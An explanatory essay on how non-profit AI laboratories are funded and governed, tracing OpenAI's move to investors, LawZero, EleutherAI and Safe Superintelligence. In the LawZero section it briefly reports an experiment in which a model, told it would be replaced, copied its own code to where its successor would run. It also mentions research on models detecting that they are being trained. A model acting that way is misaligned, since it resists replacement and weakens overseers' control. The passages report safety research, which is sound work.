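# Long-Term Research in Non-Profit AI Laboratories

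## What a non-profit AI laboratory is and who pays for it

A non-profit AI laboratory is an organisation that does research on artificial intelligence, has no owners and is not allowed to pay out its surplus. Many founders of such laboratories doubted that investors would wait for goals that might be decades off, such as a machine that matches human intelligence or a reliable way to keep such a machine safe. OpenAI, now the best known of these organisations, was founded for roughly that reason. In its launch statement of December 2015, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders added that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

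Research is long-horizon if the people doing it expect its main result ten or more years after they begin. A commercial deadline is a date by which research must yield a product, revenue or a higher company valuation. A company that raised money by promising a new model next spring has a commercial deadline, even if the date isn't in a contract.

The law can guarantee that a laboratory has no owners, but whether it must sell things or meet deadlines depends on where its money comes from. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, gives the example of AAA, the American motoring association, a non-profit that funds itself through its roadside assistance business. A company can also have owners and no products. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, took investors' money with a plan to sell nothing until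 it had built a safe superintelligence. A laboratory with neither owners nor products still has a deadline if its only grant runs out in eighteen months.

Six non-profits supply most of the evidence on how this works in practice.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who put up the first money; MIRI gives its original goal as faster progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
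- Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, founded and funded the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014, according to Ai2's *About us* (Ai2 is the institute's short name).
- OpenAI began in 2015 with $1 billion in commitments from a group that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services.
- Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to copy OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open, and their first backer, Google, gave computing time instead of money.
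- Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, in *Announcing the alignment research center*, and its early funders included the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 with gifts from the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as LawZero (2025) announced.

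### What the law asks of a charity

The rule that sets non-profits apart is that they may not pay their surplus to the people who control them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this the non-distribution constraint in "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980). A non-profit may still charge for its work, run a surplus, save it and pay its staff well, but it may not issue shares or pay dividends.

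Hansmann also argued that people accept such a rule because in some trades the buyer cannot judge what the seller delivers. A patient in an emergency does not compare hospitals, for example, but a non-profit hospital offers some assurance that nobody profits from skimping on care. Donors to long-term research are even less able to judge than the patient, because the results they pay for may not exist for twenty years.

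*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* accepts this account for hospitals but finds it incomplete, because a non-profit foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg even though anybody can judge the quality of beer. The essay proposes that a shared purpose can partly replace shareholders by motivating staff and keeping managers honest. It opens with Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, because a charitable trust has power over Anthropic's board. Including Anthropic stretches the term "non-profit", since it has shareholders and is, in the stricter sense, a commercial company.

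A charity has no shareholders, so its directors are the first to oversee its managers. The California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities* sets out their duty of care, to act as an ordinarily prudent person would in the same position, and their duty of loyalty, to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. At least 51 percent of the directors must do no other paid work for the charity and have no relatives who do. The charity's assets must permanently serve its charitable purpose. The board may dissolve the charity, but any remaining assets must go to another non-profit with the same or similar aims.

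A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, oversees the directors of charities. In California, section 12598 of the Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charities' assets. The attorney general can sue directors over unfair deals with their own charity and recover excessive pay. This is a wide remit for one office, since California had more than 109,000 registered charities according to *Attorney General Bonta Releases Updated Guide for Charities* (2024).

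None of these duties requires a board to plan over a particular period. They protect the charity's assets and its stated purpose, but a purpose such as "benefit humanity through AI" is broad enough to cover both a twenty-year research programme and a near-term product launch. A board can therefore drop the research in favour of the product without breaking any rule, even if the choice is a poor one.

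### The for-profit company with a similar name

The term "public benefit corporation" is confusing because it means an ordinary charity in California but a for-profit company with shareholders in Delaware, the state whose company law OpenAI and Anthropic use. Delaware created its form of public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and made conversion easier in 2020, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

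The Delaware Code's subchapter on *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company to name at least one public benefit in its founding certificate. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects. The test is lenient, since a decision passes if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. To sue over the balance, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The public has no right to sue under this provision.

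In July 2026, a Delaware court confirmed that directors of a PBC need not maximise shareholder value when control changes hands, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported. Directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders objected that a different deal would have paid them more. A PBC's directors may therefore put the mission ahead of money, but outsiders have very few ways to make them do so. OpenAI's operating company has been a PBC since October 2025, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

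### What the money buys

Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its next prediction is slightly less wrong. The work runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, the TPU. Compute is the general word for the processing power involved. Engineers estimate the amount with a rule of thumb:

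operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Of the six operations per parameter, about two are used to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction.

GPT-3, a 2020 model that is now very old, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At a sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that training would take one chip a century, or a thousand chips a little over five weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost around $1.75 million. That covers one successful run, but not the failed attempts and smaller experiments that come before it. Compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so a model with ten times as many of each would need a hundred times the compute, or about $175 million at the same rent.

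Salaries are the other large expense. EleutherAI tried to do without them for more than two years. Its members trained models in their spare time, and many of the core members left for jobs or to start companies. When EleutherAI announced that it was becoming an institute, it said the biggest obstacle had been that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour work week. It incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023, with more than twenty people working full-time. Non-profit laboratories that pay their staff compete for them with companies, which can offer shares that a non-profit cannot.

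How a laboratory divides its budget depends on the question it studies. Researchers who mainly do mathematics on a whiteboard need little besides their salaries. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support* lists a $265,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for ARC in March 2022. That amount might pay one or two such researchers for a year, but it would cover less than a sixth of the cost of the GPT-3 run above.

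### Who can stop the money, and when

| Source | Who can stop it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| One benefactor | The benefactor or, after a death, the trustees of the estate | At the next payment, unless a binding pledge covers it |
| Endowment | The laboratory's own board, by overspending; a long fall in the markets | Usually years |
| Project grants | The foundation that made the grant | At the end of the grant, often one to three years |
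| Government awards | The agency, or the legislature that sets its budget | At the end of the award, or earlier if its terms allow |
| Gifts of compute | The company that owns the chips | Almost at once, unless a contract forbids it |
| Sales | The customers | When a subscription or contract ends |

A single benefactor can be the most patient of these funding sources or the most abrupt, and the laboratory has little control over which. Ai2's link to its founder's estate continued after his death, and Jody Allen, a trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, sits on the institute's board. A pledge is also less secure than a payment. OpenAI's first donors committed $1 billion, but that figure was never a budget, because OpenAI said at launch that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

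Only an endowment lasts as long as long-horizon research. The laboratory invests a sum and lives on the return, so it doesn't need outsiders to renew its funding, but the sum must be large. LawZero had raised $30 million by its launch (Fortune, 2025). At a spending rate of 5 percent a year, which is typical of many endowments, that would provide $1.5 million a year, a small budget for a technical team that already had more than 15 researchers. To spend $100 million a year indefinitely, a laboratory would need a $2 billion endowment before it began.

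Most smaller laboratories therefore depend on grants, and the terms matter as much as the amounts. ARC's $265,000 was unrestricted general support, which ARC could spend as it chose. A project grant pays for specified work, so a researcher who finds a better idea halfway through has to ask the funder's permission to pursue it or wait. There are also few funders. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, backed both ARC and LawZero. By January 2026 LawZero had added the Gates Foundation as a funder, according to Fortune (2026), which makes it somewhat less vulnerable if one funder withdraws.

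Governments often support non-profit laboratories by giving them computing time. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, EleutherAI's director Stella Biderman described a grant of time on the US government's largest supercomputer that was shared by EleutherAI, the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION. She called her organisation "very much the exception rather than the rule" and asked for more public money for compute.

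EleutherAI's history also shows that donated compute can set a laboratory's timetable without anyone intending it. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave pledged the GPUs for a model on the scale of GPT-3. EleutherAI would pay nothing, but it would publicly thank CoreWeave, work on making the model cheaper to run, and publish it. Within months the volunteers had code that could train a model of 175 billion parameters, but according to EleutherAI (2021), a global GPU shortage left them waiting for the hardware. In the meantime they used spare Google chips to train a model of 6 billion parameters. The large model they released in early 2022 had 20 billion. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, the institute's funders by 2023 included CoreWeave and the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face. The non-profit had no investors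 of its own, but it relied partly on companies that had to satisfy theirs.

A non-profit laboratory that supports itself through sales depends on customers instead of donors, and customers gain the power donors would have had. The non-distribution constraint requires the laboratory to keep any surplus inside the organisation, but it still has to ship what customers want next year, so it faces commercial deadlines even without shareholders.

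### Three views and five questions

Views on whether long-term AI research needs non-profit laboratories fall roughly into three camps. Some people think it does, because owners will eventually want a return. Others answer that advanced AI costs too much for anyone but investors to fund, and that a laboratory that refuses their money will fall behind the leaders in the field. A third group thinks both sides overstate the importance of ownership, since donors, host institutions and rival laboratories also impose deadlines.

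They disagree over five questions:

1. Do longer deadlines produce better research?
2. Can donations pay for advanced AI research?
3. Do the rules meant to protect a laboratory's mission hold when large sums are at stake?
4. Did the laboratories study what they said they would study?
5. Does a plan that runs for several decades still make sense when AI changes from month to month?

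## The case for keeping long-term AI research in non-profits

The founders of OpenAI and LawZero gave nearly the same reason for choosing a non-profit, almost ten years apart. In the 2015 statement that Conn reprinted, OpenAI's founders wrote that their research was "free from financial obligations" and that their aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". LawZero said in 2025 that it was set up as a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety". Ai2 also cites its non-profit status as a reason it can take a longer view.

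Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some valuable research pays off very late, or produces results that nobody can own.
2. Investors therefore pay for less of it than would be good for society.
3. An organisation without investors can do this research.
4. Such an organisation should have no investors at all, because even a few would pull it towards work that pays sooner.

Economists argued around 1960 that investors underfund research. The claim that an AI laboratory should therefore refuse investors is newer and harder to defend.

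### Results that nobody can own

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), the economist Richard Nelson argued that firms spend much less than would be best for society on research with no particular product in view, because they count only the benefit they can capture. A basic discovery is useful in many industries, but the firm that paid for it usually works in only one or two. Nobody can patent a law of nature, and competitors can read any paper the firm publishes. A long wait and a high chance of failure discourage firms further.

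Nelson allowed an exception for firms that make many different products. The chemical company DuPont let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules without a practical aim, because it was likely to find a use for almost any new chemistry. The work led to nylon. Google and Microsoft are in a similar position today, since they sell enough different products to profit from almost any discovery in AI.

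Kenneth Arrow reached the same conclusion by treating information as a product in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Information costs almost nothing to copy, so society gains most from a discovery when everyone can use it for free, but then whoever paid for it earns nothing. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Research is risky too, and nobody can fully insure it, because full insurance would give researchers less reason to succeed. Arrow expected markets to spend too little on research, especially the most basic kind.

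Suppose a team proves that a certain way of training AI models stops them from deceiving their users. Publishing the proof would do the most good, because every developer could apply it immediately. The team would earn the most by keeping it secret and licensing it, but many models would then go on deceiving people. By contrast, a company that finds a way to make its chatbot answer faster can keep the method secret and sell the faster chatbot.

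So Nelson and Arrow's argument about underinvestment is strong for safety methods, mathematical theory and public datasets, but weak for building larger models, which investors now fund heavily.

### What a twenty-year wait does to the price

An investor who requires a return of *r* a year values a payment that will arrive in *n* years at

value today = payment ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

If a research result will be worth $1 billion in 20 years, a funder that requires a 15 percent annual return, which is plausible for a risky technology investment, would pay about $61 million for it today. A funder that requires 3 percent would pay about $554 million, or nine times as much, even though both agree on what the result will be worth and when.

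The gap widens if, as Nelson expected, the investor can capture only part of the benefit. The last column of this table shows the result if the funder can capture, or chooses to count, one-fifth of it.

| Required return | Value today of the full $1 billion | Value today of one-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $61 million | $12 million |
| 5% | $377 million | $75 million |
| 3% | $554 million | $111 million |

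Suppose a research programme costs $100 million today and produces a benefit worth $1 billion in 20 years. It would be a bargain for a funder who counts the whole benefit and discounts it at 3 percent a year. An investor who needs a 15 percent annual return and can capture a fifth of the benefit would pay no more than $12 million. Most of this difference comes from the long wait. If the benefit were five years away, the full benefit would be worth $863 million today at 3 percent and $497 million at 15 percent, less than a twofold gap.

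A non-profit's own discount rate is above zero. A foundation that funds a laboratory gives up other uses of the money, such as investing it at 5 percent or buying malaria nets this year. The laboratory might also close before it finishes, or somebody else might get the result first. If the chance of either happening is 5 percent each year, the chance of getting through 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. That reduces the $554 million to about $198 million.

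Part of the investor's 15 percent compensates for this kind of risk. Investors expect many of their bets to fail and need the successful ones to cover the losses. A non-profit faces the same chance of failure, and using a lower rate doesn't remove it. Its advantage is that it can count benefits to other people and doesn't have to return money by a fixed date, as a venture capital fund typically must after about ten years. A large foundation or a government can also spread its risk over many more projects than most investors can.

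### Why no investors at all?

Arrow argued that the government, or another body that does not base its decisions on profit and loss, should finance research. This leaves open who should do the research. Governments often pay companies to do it, so a laboratory could have owners and still take public money for its long-term projects. People who think it should have no owners must also argue that investors do harm even when someone else pays for the long-term work.

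The best argument I would expect them to make concerns staff.

A laboratory might have 20 researchers on a safety problem that could take 15 years and another 20 on a product due in the spring. If the product runs late, the managers can borrow five people from the safety team for a few months. The loss to the safety research may not show for years, but investors will notice a late product within a quarter. Each transfer is reasonable, but after several, the safety project has hardly anyone left. Investors don't have to ask for these transfers, because the managers already know that a late product will get them into trouble.

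This is only a tendency, since a company with patient owners would avoid the problem and a non-profit that depended on sales would still face it. The argument therefore holds only if investors are less reliably patient than a board with no financial stake, and neither Nelson nor Arrow addressed that empirical question.

### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI's 2015 statement was largely about preparing for human-level AI when nobody could predict its arrival. It noted that AI had already surprised researchers in both directions. People had once expected that solving chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the winning programs mostly searched through huge numbers of moves. Then deep learning, in which a network adjusts itself to fit data, began to produce outstanding results after decades of work. The founders concluded that a leading laboratory should already exist when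 human-level AI came within reach, and that it should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* covered the launch and judged that much more would be needed for "even toddler-like levels of intelligence". On that view, the research would take a long time, and an organisation with $1 billion in pledges and no shareholders looked well prepared because it could work for years without having to show a profit.

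The founders also tied the non-profit form to openness. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. This is close to what Arrow's analysis recommends, with donors paying for the research and everyone using the results for free. The founders also hoped the goal and the structure would help with hiring by being "what matters most to the best in the field".

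It is difficult for a non-profit to remain a leading laboratory until human-level AI arrives, because it has to keep up with its rivals, whose spending determines much of the cost. OpenAI's statement gave no estimate of that cost. Its promise of openness was also loose, because it encouraged people to publish but did not require them to. OpenAI later changed the wording of its mission too.

### Bengio's argument for LawZero

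OpenAI named Yoshua Bengio as an adviser in its 2015 statement. By the time he launched LawZero, he doubted that commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their missions, according to his comments to the *Financial Times* reported in The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. He noted that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

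In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared AI development to driving his family up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog. He argued that competition between companies and between countries encourages developers to speed up. A company that slowed down to make its models safer might lose customers to one that didn't, even if the people running both would rather go slowly. Bengio wanted a laboratory outside that competition.

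Bengio also thought companies were building the wrong kind of system. They were increasingly developing agents, AI systems that plan and act to reach goals, and some had behaved badly in tests. In one experiment he described, a model learned it was about to be replaced and copied its own code to where the new version would run. He suspected that training AI to imitate and please people was part of the problem.

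His alternative is Scientist AI, a design for a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. In an overview on LawZero's research page, Damiano Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. They want to increase the intelligence while limiting the goals and affordances. Their training method has two main ingredients:

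- **Contextualisation** separates facts from people's claims about them. An ordinary language model learns to continue a web page that says the Earth is flat. Scientist AI would instead learn from the fact that somebody wrote this, and would look for the best explanation of why they did.
- **Consequence invariance** means that the training process gives the system no feedback on what its predictions lead to. A forecaster whose bonus rose with a company's share price might learn to issue forecasts that push the price up. If the system's score never depends on how people react to a prediction, training gives it no such incentive.

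The finished Scientist AI would estimate how likely one statement is, given others. Its first planned use is as a guardrail for agents. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, a September 2026 paper, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and the guardrail would block the patch if the probability of harm exceeded a set limit. The paper also calls for independent verification and other controls around the predictor, which seems wise because an honest prediction can still be wrong.

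A guardrail of this kind illustrates Nelson's point about benefits that the funder can't capture. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) quotes Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, on what would happen if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product: "We'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place." If LawZero had shareholders, they would lose their money in that situation.

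### LawZero at the end of 2026

Bengio estimated that LawZero's launch funding of nearly $30 million would last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that the total had passed $35 million by August 2025, when the foundation added a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026).

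Governments committed much larger sums. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, according to its announcement. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money would pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and Ramadori told Patriquin that he could see it reaching 100 within a year.

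The research so far is mainly theory and early experiments. In the summer of 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical safety case for Scientist AI. The paper gives separate arguments that the predictor would be accurate and that it would be safe, and it derives a bound on the risk. The argument for accuracy relies on engineering assumptions that a working system would have to meet.

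In a separate experiment, Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues studied existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One disturbance was dropout, which developers use during training, so the researchers discuss whether models might be able to detect that they are being trained. The answer would be useful to anyone who tests AI systems, whether or not Scientist AI works.

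LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. This makes it an odd example of long-horizon research. Bengio set it up because he thought the danger was close, and its first budget covered a year and a half. His argument supports keeping safety research away from owners but gives little support to the idea that the research needs decades. LawZero's independence from governments is also less clear than at its launch. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the investment in LawZero as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", a national aim that was not part of LawZero's original case.

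### Trust and the race for credit

Hansmann's point about hospitals also applies to an AI laboratory's motives. A laboratory that cannot pay out profits has one less reason to mislead people. When a company says it delayed a model for safety reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was dangerous or just unfinished. When a company publishes a reassuring safety assessment of the AI agents it sells, the assessment may be honest, but the company would profit from it either way.

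Founders' choice of a non-profit is some evidence that they care mainly about the mission. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all founders care mainly about the mission and half mainly about getting rich. If 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second choose a non-profit, then 80 percent of non-profits will have founders who care mainly about the mission. The same reasoning applies whenever giving up ownership deters founders who want to get rich more than it deters the others. The evidence is weaker if founders can later convert the laboratory into a company and take shares, because they then give up much less by starting as a non-profit.

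One objection is that money is only one reason people rush or deceive themselves. Scientists also want to publish first, because credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever does. Bengio's history supports this objection. In an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he admitted that he had long played down the risks of AI so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor for much of that time, and he had founded Mila, a non-profit institute.

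Supporters of non-profits can reply that a race for credit does less damage than a race for profit. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in "Toward a New Economics of Science" (1994) that rewarding scientists for being first encourages them to disclose what they find, whereas companies often profit from secrecy. A researcher who loses the race can at least use the winner's results. Losing also tends to do less harm to a researcher, who may lose a paper, than to a company, which may lose the revenue that pays its staff.

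This reply addresses secrecy better than it addresses haste. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing every year will still choose problems they can finish in a year, whoever owns the laboratory. A non-profit's directors don't need shareholders' consent to offer ten-year posts or to stop judging researchers by how many papers they publish, but non-profit status doesn't oblige them to do either.

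## The case for taking investors' money

People who would take investors' money argue that a laboratory cannot serve its mission, however free it is, if it cannot pay for the experiments that would answer its question. Even a ten-year post is little use to a researcher who can't afford the experiment. Ilya Sutskever made this argument to Elon Musk in July 2017 by comparing AI with physics. He said physicists whose particle accelerator is too small have "no shot at figuring out how the universe works", and he thought AI researchers with slow computers were in the same position.

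His email appears in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a collection that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to include, so the collection is one side's evidence, but the emails date from years before the lawsuit.

### What OpenAI expected to spend

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that big clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind because the technology had changed. A large cluster used to let a company run many experiments side by side, but it could not run one big experiment any faster, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then researchers learned to split a single training run across hundreds of chips, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever believed that 95 percent of progress came from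 running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

Sutskever added in his July email that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are testing if they wait much longer. Within that time, only more hardware allows a bigger experiment. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year.

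Donors could have covered that. But Sutskever also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and donors would have struggled to keep pace. If spending started at $18 million and tripled annually, it would reach $162 million in the third year and about $4.4 billion in the sixth.

OpenAI's own estimates rose over the years:

| Date | What OpenAI's leaders expected to need |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | $100 million, the amount Sam Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise |
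| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion in hardware to build AGI |
| November 2017 | At most $150 million for 2018 |
| 2019 | About $10 billion to build AGI |
| December 2024 | More than they had previously imagined |

The donations were much smaller. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), published that December, gives the cash total as $137 million, about 14 percent of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced. Amazon had also given $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses had given at least $50 million each. Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure. He worried in 2015 that $100 million would sound hopeless, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

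OpenAI said in 2024 that its founders realised in 2017 they would need billions of dollars a year. Documents from the time suggest less urgency. In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman put the upper limit for 2018 at $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. Three months later OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit and with a cap on investors' returns. The new arm soon raised more than $100 million, and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

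OpenAI turned to investors well before its money ran out because of a forecast of its costs, which turned out to be too low. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which would have used up most of the cash OpenAI ever received in donations. Sutskever was much less accurate about timing, since he expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020.

### What Musk and the other founders proposed

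Neither Altman nor Musk had started out wanting a conventional charity. Altman's first pitch to Musk, in May 2015, was for a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world while its staff earned "startup-like compensation". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints the pitch from court records. That November, Musk suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.

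By July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI. Brockman proposed that it become a research and hardware company in 2018 and later a government project.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50 to 60 percent of the shares. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, which he said would "unequivocally" give him initial control. He said this would change quickly, because he expected the board to grow to about 16 people, leaving him with roughly a quarter of the influence. He told the others that they must not "lose moral high ground" in the change, and in September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose.

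Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might not give it up when the time came. They had doubts about Altman too, and told him they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk ended the talks that afternoon. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

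Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, with a budget of $1 billion straight away. The others refused. He left in February 2018, and in December he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Musk had reason to feel misled. He told Brockman in November 2017 that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash, although he had expected to be one donor among several. Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, and that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI responds that Musk already knew what the two men preferred, and that they never accepted his terms for committing to the non-profit. Musk later sued over the change.

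The two sides disagreed much more about who should control the company than about whether to create one. Their agreement about the money is good evidence that donations looked inadequate, since Musk had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in 2017. But the September email also supports the case against taking investors' money. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the thought of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pushed harder on control. OpenAI had no investors at that point, so the prospect of shares alone had influenced them.

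### Learning from products

Another reason to run a business, according to OpenAI, is that releasing products teaches researchers things they can't learn in a laboratory. Its first product, in 2020, gave other companies paid access to GPT-3. OpenAI says this taught it how much safety in the real world differed from what it had expected.

OpenAI's "Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse" (2022) gives examples. Before releasing its language model, the company's staff had worried a lot about political disinformation. The misuse they later found included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies, which they had done little to plan for. A research team could have thought of medical spam but would have struggled to guess how common it would be. Millions of users also try far more things than any team of testers can.

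This is a good argument for releasing systems, but a weaker one for having investors. A non-profit can run a public service and study how people use it, but someone has to pay for the chips that process each request. Publishing a model for people to run on their own machines, as EleutherAI did, is much cheaper, but the laboratory learns little about what they do with it.

OpenAI says it built the product because it had to show investors that the technology could earn money, and that it learned about safety in the process. A company that needs revenue has to keep its product on the market, whereas a laboratory that released systems mainly to learn might run a small trial and stop when it had its answer.

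Releasing a product also teaches developers most about failures that are frequent and survivable. They can count spam and adjust their filters, but they can't safely learn by trial and error about a system capable of a catastrophe. A release affects competitors too. OpenAI considers the rival chatbots and open models that followed its own a benefit of its work, but Bengio would probably consider many of them harmful.

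### Bell Labs and the decline of corporate science

Companies with shareholders have supported research for decades at a time, and AT&T's Bell Labs is the usual example. The telephone company and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up the lab in 1925. In the 1930s its research director, Mervin Kelly, hoped to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges with electronic ones. His researchers made the first transistor in 1947, but electronic exchanges took until the 1960s. Claude Shannon was also at Bell Labs when he published his mathematical theory of information in 1948.

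AT&T could wait for results from its research because it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Its local companies contributed part of their revenue to the research, and customers could not switch to a cheaper rival. It also expected to be running the same network in thirty years, so it could use an improvement whenever it came. But the public got much of the benefit only because the government insisted. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties.

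The monopoly ended in 1984, when another antitrust settlement broke up AT&T. Lucent, an equipment maker, took over Bell Labs in 1996, and the lab's research shrank as Lucent struggled. By 2008 the lab's next owner, Alcatel-Lucent, was pulling out of basic physics, the field that had produced the transistor.

Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi looked for the same pattern across large American companies from 1980 to 2006 in "The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D" (2018). They used scientific papers by company researchers as a measure of research, and patents as a measure of technical knowledge. Companies in a range of industries published less over time. Stock market investors also came to place less value on a company's scientific research, while the value they placed on its patents held steady.

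The fall in companies' publications went along with foreign competition and with companies narrowing their range of products, which fits Nelson's point about firms with many products. Arora and his colleagues found that changes in publishing habits, such as greater secrecy, did not explain the fall. Nor had science become less useful to inventors.

Their data end before the boom in AI research at Google, Microsoft and Meta, which shows that the decline was not permanent. But those companies are rather like AT&T in that they sell many products, are very profitable and are hard to dislodge. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google's income paid for the AI laboratory DeepMind, which it bought in 2014 and which, by Sutskever's estimate, borrowed 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for its Go-playing program AlphaGo. The history supports only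 the claim that companies with secure profits and many products can do long-term research, for as long as the profits last. A start-up that needs to raise money again in eighteen months has neither secure profits nor many products.

### Investors who agree to wait

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an attempt to get investors' money without their deadlines. Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 and planned no interim products. SSI describes its arrangement roughly as patient capital, which is funding whose investors agree to wait many years for a return. It says its business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

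It has certainly raised the money. The forecasting company FutureSearch lists three rounds in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026):

- $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion
- $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion
- $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, at an undisclosed valuation

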